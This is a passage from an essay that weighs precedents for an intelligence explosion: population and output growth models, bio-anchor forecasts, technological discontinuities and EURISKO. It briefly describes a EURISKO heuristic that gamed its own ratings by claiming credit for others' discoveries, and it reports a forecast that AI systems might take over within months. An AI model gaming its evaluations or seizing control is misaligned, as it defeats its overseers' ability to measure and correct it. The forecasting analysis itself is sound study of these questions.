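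That is roughly where the person in isolation would be now. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On November 20, 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Davidson's model leaves out this progress and counts 2025 as one more year without AGI, the same as 1957.

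### A base rate that stopped working

Mathematics also shows that a reference class with good data can still give a poor forecast. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, about 24 of 4,000 open problems should be solved in a year. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks, out of about 4,000 it had given them (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The average solution took about three hours of computing.

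AI Impacts and OpenAI used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have picked ones that looked approachable, which could explain some of the gap. But thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the solved problems included 90 of the top 500 in one ranking. At the old rate, about three of those 500 would be solved each year.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. At the beginning of 2026, someone using Laplace's rule and counting every year since then would have given it a 1 in 168 chance of being resolved within the year, which is almost exactly the AI Impacts rate. Its resolution that year would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong, since events with a probability of 1 in 168 do happen. Resolving 90 out of 500 open problems in a matter of weeks is much harder to explain by chance at that rate.

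The problems hadn't become any easier. The rate of 1 in 170 from the AI Impacts data fairly summarized what human mathematicians could achieve in a year, but then something other than human mathematicians began doing the work. Counting mathematicians instead of years would not have caught the change, because there were about as many mathematicians as before. djbinder writes that the event has "no precedent in the history of science", and a forecaster relying on the old rate would have had no warning of it.

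This has little effect on Davidson's estimate, because he gave the conjectures the least weight, but it is more worrying for the approach in general. All four of his classes record how fast people have solved problems or built things without much help from AI. That may be a reasonable guide to how long people need to build an AI that can do AI research, but it stops being one at about the point where an explosion starts, because AI would then be doing the research. It would still be wrong to expect AI research to speed up as much as mathematics has, because new ideas in AI often have to wait for expensive experiments, while mathematicians need no laboratory.

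### How quickly evidence should take over

Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point. He suggested that someone who began at 5% could then ask whether the rest of the evidence supported a higher or lower figure. He also said that a prior is sometimes unnecessary, as with the release date of the next iPhone once the company has announced it.

There is no announcement for an intelligence explosion, but moderately strong evidence would already make the choice of prior much less important. Suppose the forecasters who said 12.3% and 2.6% learn something ten times as likely if an explosion will begin within ten years as if it won't. Bayes' rule moves them to 58% and 21%. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, they reach 93% and 73%, so the higher forecast, which was nearly five times the lower one, is now less than a third larger. But they would have to agree on the factor of a hundred,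 which requires some idea of how AI research works and what is slowing it down.

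## Economic and population growth as a precedent

Past acceleration in economic and population growth offers some evidence for an intelligence explosion, and it is the precedent people cite most often. World population grew by roughly 0.005% a year around 10,000 BC and by 2% a year around 1960, after people had taken up farming and then industry. Many economists think a feedback loop was at work, in which more people had more ideas and better ideas fed more people. Extrapolating this pattern also led to a forecast that population would become infinite in November 2026, which did not happen.

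### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but they supposed that human populations might grow faster as they got larger, because people can communicate and cooperate. They let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, and the power that fitted best was about 1.01, which means the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population.

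If so, the number of people added each year is proportional to the population squared. With N for population, t for time and c for a constant:

1. dN/dt = cN².
2. Dividing by N² gives d(1/N)/dt = −c, so 1/N falls at a steady rate.
3. From a starting population N₀, 1/N = 1/N₀ − ct. This reaches zero at t = 1/(cN₀), and there N is infinite.

Since cN₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is one divided by the current growth rate. A population on this curve growing at 1% a year would reach that point in 100 years, and one growing at 2% would reach it in 50.

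The best fit had the population becoming infinite in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), von Foerster's team chose Friday, November 13, evidently as a joke. The team also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population figures of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. This steady improvement over a thousand years makes the forecast look very trustworthy.

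A month before the date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite. It is a little over eight billion. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and halved over the next fifty years. During the 1970s, it fell below the rate needed to stay on the curve, which was about 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Growth averaged 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, according to the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

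The population itself took much longer to fall behind, because by 1970 it was about 400 million ahead of the curve. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the visible departure from the curve to around 2000. So anyone who compared the forecast with the number of people alive would have found no shortfall for about twenty years after growth had become too slow to sustain the forecast.

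For most of history, people who produced more food raised more children. This link between prosperity and larger families broke in the twentieth century, when richer people began having fewer children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

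### Kremer's loop

Von Foerster's team loosely explained their curve by cooperation. Kremer showed that ordinary economics could produce the same curve under three assumptions.

- Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population.
- Land is fixed, so at any given level of technology, adding people lowers income per person.
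- As Thomas Malthus argued, population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at about the same income.

If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. The population growth rate is then proportional to the rate of improvement in technology, which is proportional to population. In Kremer's table, population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960 and its growth rate rose about 450-fold, roughly in proportion. The feedback is weaker if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of population, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

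Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that began with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. There were few such societies, but the comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve is, because many quantities that have risen over time would follow a similar curve. The same test would not work for modern countries. Belgium, to use Kremer's example, has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from everywhere.

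A fuller version of his model accounts for the falling birth rate. People can only reproduce so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise above subsistence. If people on high incomes choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually declines. On this account, the loop ended because rapid technological progress had made people richer, rather than because the world ran out of food or space.

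### Hanson's growth modes

Once wealth started to outgrow population, the number of people became a poor measure of what humanity could do. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) therefore used world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, to study growth over the last two million years. A single hyperbola fitted these figures poorly, with an average error of 10%. Hanson preferred a model of three periods of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In his 2000 revision, the doubling time of output is 224,000 years under hunting, 909 years under farming, and 6.3 years under industry.

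To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier transitions had. Farming economies grew about 240 times faster than hunting economies, and industrial economies about 145 times faster than farming ones. As a third example, he used the growth of animal brains before humans, which had a doubling time of 34 million years, about 150 times longer than that of the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson admitted that this sounds fantastic, but thought that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

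The narrow range is misleading. It comes from only three ratios, one of which compares economic growth with growth in brain size. Hanson also tried a model that added four exponentials, and it fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. That model gives a doubling time for the next mode of about 18 days to 4 years.

Hanson tested his preferred model by giving it only the data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold, and it put the changeover to industry at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, very close to 6.3, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But 6.3 years is itself only a fitted number, and the world economy has never doubled that quickly. Because the model treats the changeover as gradual, it implies a doubling time of about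 thirteen years for the first two decades of this century, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single accelerating curve but added chance to it. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate is roughly

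s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth rises with size. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, output can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman fitted the equation to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got a B of 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the first term by 46%. The shocks make a big difference to timing. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

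Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible without making it inevitable. But starting from 2019, the fitted model has a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that no explosion ever comes. These figures hold only if the equation is right, and Roodman says it leaves a great deal out.

Roodman's model has a mixed record on past periods. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulations, but he had fitted the model to those same figures. As a harder test, he refitted it using only the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the earlier data by then included the start of industrial growth. All four figures since 1990 were at low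 percentiles. The model therefore predicted growth that was too slow for the whole nineteenth century and too fast for the last few decades, whereas the errors of a correct equation would be scattered evenly over time.

Roodman still takes the curve seriously because economic theory implies that growth accelerates when output can be invested in better technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests that output and doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. That triples the inputs, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. Textbook models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a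 fixed rate regardless of spending. Roodman concludes that economists find accelerating growth easier to explain than steady growth.

One unimpressed reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought that any model of early growth would naturally stop fitting at some point. That is a fair warning about the end of the curve, but it doesn't explain why growth sped up for so long.

### How much of the acceleration is real

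All of these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Kremer took his three oldest population figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) pointed out in a later version of his paper that this article was not peer reviewed and cites no sources. Roodman's figures for output before AD 1 are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence, about $400 a year. For population, he uses an uncertainty range of 25% either way in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC.

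Ben Garfinkel examined these sources and newer archaeological data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted growth against population using only the data up to 1700, the exponent could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show that the growth rate rose with population before industrialization.

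Garfinkel thinks it is at least as plausible that the industrial revolution was a one-off. Farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals, while industrial ones use fossil fuels and organised research. As an example, he cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that labour-saving machines were profitable to invent in England because a trade boom had made wages unusually high and coal was unusually cheap. If something like that is right, the speed-up depended on particular conditions in one country, and there is no underlying trend that would lead us to expect another.

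In reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the early data are too poor to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could erase the apparent speed-up over the following 1,500 years. But growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the one period with usable records, and he thought a few separate exponentials fitted that period very poorly. He also argued that the many differences between farming and industry make a sudden jump harder to explain, because separate changes would normally arrive at different times and add up to a smooth change. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost.

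The records are not enough to show which of the two stories is right, and Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed less than it may seem. Garfinkel called the stories about equally plausible. Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from history, but he thought even that was an important correction for people who assume the future will look like the last few decades.

The last two centuries, for which the data are much better, do not fit a smooth acceleration well. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, without any lasting speed-up, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at close to its average rate in both decades, total growth fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%, even though the economy had become much larger. World output did better, partly because poorer countries were catching up, but that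 source of growth ends once they have caught up.

Roodman calls the steady growth a puzzle and thinks it may be a temporary pause in acceleration. A simpler reading is that the feedback loop has been incomplete, because greater wealth no longer makes the population grow faster. Ideas have become harder to find, and rich countries have kept growing steadily by moving more people into research. They can't do that indefinitely if the population stops growing.

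### AI as the missing link

Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI could bring it back. Before the slowdown, wealth supported more people, some of whom became inventors, and their inventions produced more wealth. Industry then kept producing wealth, but the wealth no longer led to more people. If AI can do research, a company can turn money directly into researchers by buying computers and running more copies. Ord describes how this restores the feedback in growth equations. The AI workforce is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so a discovery that improves the software also enlarges the workforce.

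AI labour can also multiply much faster than people did. Human population never grew by much more than 2% a year, and each new inventor took about two decades to raise. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year.

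This is a good reply to the claim that falling birth rates rule out another acceleration, but it depends on AI replacing researchers fully. If some essential step still needs a person, the number of people will continue to limit growth. Chips and power stations also take years to build. Something like the fall in birth rates could also happen again. Parents in 1970 could have supported more children than parents in 1870, but mostly wanted other things. The owners of AI systems might likewise find that selling the systems' labour pays better than using it for research on the next system.

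### Possibility, speed and dates

Population growth only partly meets the first test for a precedent, which is that the thing being improved also does the improving. People produced ideas that allowed the population to grow, but in Kremer's model each person remains as inventive as before. That resembles a growing workforce of identical AI copies more than I. J. Good's chain of ever better designers. On the second test, the gains did feed back, but only after children had grown up, so the generation time was never much under twenty years. On the third test, people have now observed the acceleration of population through to its end, when it levelled off.

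Growth rates have risen more than a hundredfold since the beginning of farming, whether smoothly or in jumps, so the record is useful evidence that today's rate could change. It doesn't show that the next change will be upward. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the simulated economy still took off, but then crashed to nothing.

The historical record is much less informative about speed. Hanson's factor of a hundred or more is an average over two economic transitions, and in both, the feedback loop behind growth depended on raising children and on human institutions. If AI does the research, neither has to limit the speed of growth, so the old factor could easily be too low. It could also be too high if the next feedback loop is slowed by the need to build factories.

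For dates the record is nearly worthless, because the answer depends so heavily on which curve and which data the forecaster picks.

| Curve | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's hyperbola | World population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola | World output over two million years | 2004 |
| Roodman's random hyperbola | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |
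| The same, one figure per decade after 1950 | World output over a million years | 2041 (median) |
| The same, one figure per year after 1950 | World output over a million years | 2060 (median) |
| The same, one figure per decade after 1950 | World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 (median) |

Hanson's growth modes are no better for forecasting. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as much growth as animal brains did, the next mode should begin in 2072. Roodman's median date shifts by 128 years depending on whether he counts people or output, and his margin of 16 years either way doesn't account for that difference.

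## Evolution, the human brain and past inventions as precedents

Economic models of growth assume that people can already invent things. The evolution of that ability is another possible precedent for an intelligence explosion, because it happened quickly by evolutionary standards and with what looks like a modest change to the brain. Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate when AI will match it, and searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and for machines that improved themselves.

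### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees can crack nuts with stones, but humans, whose brains are about three times as large, have landed on the Moon. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how people argue from this that AI's abilities may also rise sharply at some point, since humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, a much faster rate than in earlier evolution.

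Yudkowsky made a more careful version of the argument in 2013. A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body needs, so larger brains could spread only if the extra tissue helped survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it used. If each addition had helped less than the one before, growth should soon have stopped, but it went on for about two million years. Yudkowsky inferred that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring was improving too. The inference isn't conclusive, because cooking and meat could have made it easier to supply a large brain with energy without making the extra tissue any more useful.

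On this reading, AI would reach human level with little warning. An AI with a chimpanzee's talent for research would be useless to a laboratory, but a fairly small improvement would make it extremely valuable. The computation used in the largest training runs has been tripling about every nine months.

Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection wasn't favouring technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends on skills such as finding fruit and dealing with rivals, so small changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at inventing could go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour inventing, the gains came quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early. He also argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, because slightly worse versions of things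 are easier to build, and that this version will already transform the economy.

Christiano therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even his "slow" take-off would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, they disagreed mainly about what the world would look like before anyone had a superintelligent AI.

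Christiano's reply depends on developers optimising for the abilities that matter. They train AI on what they can measure, such as predicting text or passing tests with checkable answers. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) lists research judgement and creativity among the skills in which AI still seemed to lag behind human researchers early that year. If current training barely rewards one of these skills, a developer who learns to reward it could see a jump like the one in human evolution. The reply is therefore weaker for abilities that are hard to measure.

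Culture is another reason to be careful with the comparison, because much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and passed on. People with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering for most of the past 300,000 years, and someone raised alone would not invent much. Language models train on much of that accumulated knowledge from the beginning, so they can't get a sudden boost from acquiring culture for the first time, but they also don't need 300,000 years to build it up.

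So far, the run-up has looked more like Christiano's prediction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a person. According to Cotra, who now works there, that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Models were already useful when they could complete only tasks that take a programmer an hour or two. But this record covers only the period in which people still direct the research, and Yudkowsky's jump could come after that.

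A continuous take-off can still come soon and move fast. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, and thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

### The brain as a yardstick for dates

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina's processing to estimate that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive with them, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

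Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain but not to train one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more thorough forecast that included training. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes her five-step method in detail.

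1. Choose something in biology that produced human intelligence, and estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it took. Cotra called these estimates biological anchors.
2. Adjust each estimate for how engineering usually compares with nature and for what machine learning has already shown, then spread it into a probability distribution.
3. Weight the anchors and add them up. This gives a probability for each amount of computation that training might need, using the algorithms of 2020.
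4. Project how much computation a project could afford in each later year, counting better algorithms as extra computation.
5. For any year, find the share of the distribution from step 3 that lies below the affordable amount. That share is the probability that a project can afford a transformative model by then.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
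| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

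Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest because the human brain's training can be counted as either one person's upbringing or all of evolution. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over a 32-year upbringing, or about 10⁹ seconds, it performs about 10²⁴. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and partly because systems trained with amounts near the low end had already failed to be transformative. The evolution estimate has to include every ancestor. She assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm performing some 10⁴ operations a second, for about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

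The anchors in between depend heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It is short for learning to type, where mistakes show at once, and long for learning to run a research programme, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. For a given number of training examples, making each one a thousand times longer can raise the computation by a similar factor. Cotra considered this length, anywhere from one second to about 32 years, the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

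For the fourth step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

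### How the anchors fared

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later measurements. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, where she had assumed about 30%. Her main source was one study of image classification programs, and she had lowered its figure because progress on such a narrow task might be unusually fast. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

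By Alexander's account, Cotra expected effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. The most advanced model of 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Reaching 10³⁴ FLOP from there, near the middle of her anchors, would take twenty years at the slower rate and less than eleven at the faster one.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. In 2023, Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

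Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that no choice of biological quantity could give a date. A brain runs on 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Everyone can see that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems better only because people know less about it. In his view the date depends on three things:

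- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can graph;
- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to graph;
- how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which almost nobody knows anything.

The brain is one data point on how much computation evolution needed to produce intelligence without any knowledge. Knowledge can reduce the computation needed, and it mostly accumulates, so Yudkowsky expected estimates like Cotra's to be too late. He also noted that her median forecast was thirty years away, as in many earlier AI forecasts.

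He was right about the direction of the error and about which part of the model was weakest. A further objection from David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, supports him. Cotra had estimated how far machine learning fell short of the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that those comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the state of AI in 2020.

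Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a very different route to AI if the existing one was going to take until 2050. Alexander thinks that this had not happened by early 2026, and that progress had stayed surprisingly smooth and measurable. Cotra's framework therefore did better than Yudkowsky implied when he called forecasting from biology "the trick that never works". The corrected date of 2030 is weaker evidence for the framework than it looks, because Crox chose the new growth rates after seeing five years of data. Epoch AI suggests using the anchors more modestly, as a soft upper limit. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so if it becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer approach might work sooner.

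Cotra has since moved her own dates much closer. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, mainly because she decided that AI capable of automating AI research would be enough, even if it couldn't yet do other sciences. In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, she expected AI to outdo the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. By November she was saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She based the recent changes on evidence about what AI systems can do, so her 2020 estimates of brain computation are now mostly of historical interest.

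### Sudden jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for a precedent in technology by studying how often progress has jumped far ahead of its earlier trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the tallest buildings had been gaining a metre every ten years and somebody built one 20 metres taller, that would be a 200-year jump.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen had a jump of a century or more. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them worth at least a century. Many came from patchy records or unclear trends, so Katja Grace (2020), who led the project, also gave a stricter count: ten events that clearly broke from the earlier trend by a century or more, and another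 five that did so by ten to a hundred years. The ten include one of the first Egyptian pyramids, the first transatlantic telegraph and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the first ones about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but it found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Early bombs were extremely expensive. A forecaster asking in 1940 whether explosives were about to improve suddenly would have needed to say which measure they meant. The same applies to AI, since a model's score on a mathematics test could jump while the cost of automating a laboratory fell smoothly.

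Fifteen of the 38 trends (39%) contained large jumps, but the researchers had picked trends that they thought might contain them. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. This was a sensible way to find out whether large jumps happen and what causes them, but it can't show how common they are. AI Impacts (2015) makes the same point and suggests using the figure only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Nobody has a list of all technology trends from which to draw a fair sample, and a single invention can count several times if it affects several measures.

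Measuring jumps in years of progress causes another problem, because a century of progress is a far larger increase on a fast trend than on a slow one. If something improves by 2% a year, a sevenfold jump equals a century of progress. If it doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, the jump would have to be about 10¹⁵-fold. Effective computation in AI grows 10.7-fold a year, so even ten years of progress would be a twenty-billion-fold increase. AI could therefore improve fast enough to overwhelm every institution that deals with it without ever producing a jump that AI Impacts would count.

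A jump can also happen without a feedback loop. For example, building a taller pyramid did not help anybody design the next one. An intelligence explosion could proceed through many small steps, each coming sooner than the last, instead of a single jump. The list shows that trends can break abruptly, but it provides little information about whether AI will keep improving itself.

### A program and an industry that improved themselves

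In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program that meets the first test for a precedent unusually well. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next and what counts as interesting. AM started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then stalled. Lenat thought it had run out of suitable heuristics, because rules that worked well for sets were poor guides to more advanced mathematics.

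Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to invent heuristics. It stored its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so it could alter them too, including the ones it used for altering heuristics. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of the game *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships under long, complicated rules. EURISKO's odd-looking fleet won. The organisers changed the rules for the next year's tournament, and EURISKO won again.

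The self-improvement did not continue. Lenat let the program run overnight and discarded the bad results each morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory. Some of the program's changes were useless. One heuristic, for example, earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for other valuable discoveries. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later explained why AM had done so well at first. It made small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, which often happen to produce another meaningful idea in elementary mathematics but mostly produce nonsense in other fields. Lenat concluded that his programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and from 1984 he worked on Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand.

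EURISKO is a small, complete example of what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. It is weak evidence about today's AI, because it fizzled for lack of broad knowledge, which language models have in abundance. It is still a good reason to ask where each new round of improvements would come from, because a system that needs a person to sort good changes from bad ones can improve only as fast as that person works.

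Computer chips have been part of a much larger loop for about half a century. Engineers use computers to lay out, connect and check the parts of each new chip, because no one could place billions of transistors by hand. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a millionfold, so the designers' tools became enormously more powerful. Yet the number kept doubling about every two years, and the research effort behind each doubling kept rising. This steady pace fits Yudkowsky's guess that computing power was not what held the engineers back. Better computers may have been essential for keeping up the pace, but they didn't accelerate it. Engineers still had to solve new physical problems, and manufacturers had to spend years building factories.

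People disagree about what would happen to this loop if AI took over the engineers' part. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, around 2004, why chips would keep improving at the same rate once AI could think thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because human thinking had produced the trend and he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once something much faster did the thinking. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about design, because the steady two-year doubling comes from an industry run by human engineers and can't show how fast one without them would improve. But factories would still limit the pace, however quickly AI designed the chips.

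| Candidate | Tests it passes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | None. Natural selection improved brains, and brains did not speed up natural selection. | An abrupt take-off if useful abilities go unrewarded until late; a continuous one if developers reward them throughout |
| The brain as a yardstick | None. It is a quantity, with no process to observe. | A median of about 2050 with Cotra's growth rates, and about 2030 with measured ones |
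| Jumps in technology | One. People saw how they ended. | Abrupt progress is possible, at an unknown rate |
| EURISKO | Two. It altered its own methods, and Lenat saw the gains run out. | A fizzle, unless the system can find and check new ideas without help |
| Chips that help design chips | Part of one. Chips improve the tools for designing chips, but engineers do much of the work. | Steady exponential growth for as long as people and factories set the pace |

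## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Without past cases to study, researchers can write equations for how research works and calculate what follows when AI does the research. The results depend on parameters such as how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. Nobody has measured these parameters for AI that improves itself without people, because that would require watching at least the start of an intelligence explosion. A small change in their values can determine whether the calculated growth is explosive.

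### The standard equation

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The model's behavior depends mostly on the two exponents.

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, because people duplicate one another's work.
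- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as technology advances.

With β above 0, human researchers can sustain steady growth only if their number keeps rising. AI changes this because improving AI software has the same effect as adding researchers. Ord sets out the calculation.

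1. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power. With computing power C, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
3. Adding the exponents of A gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

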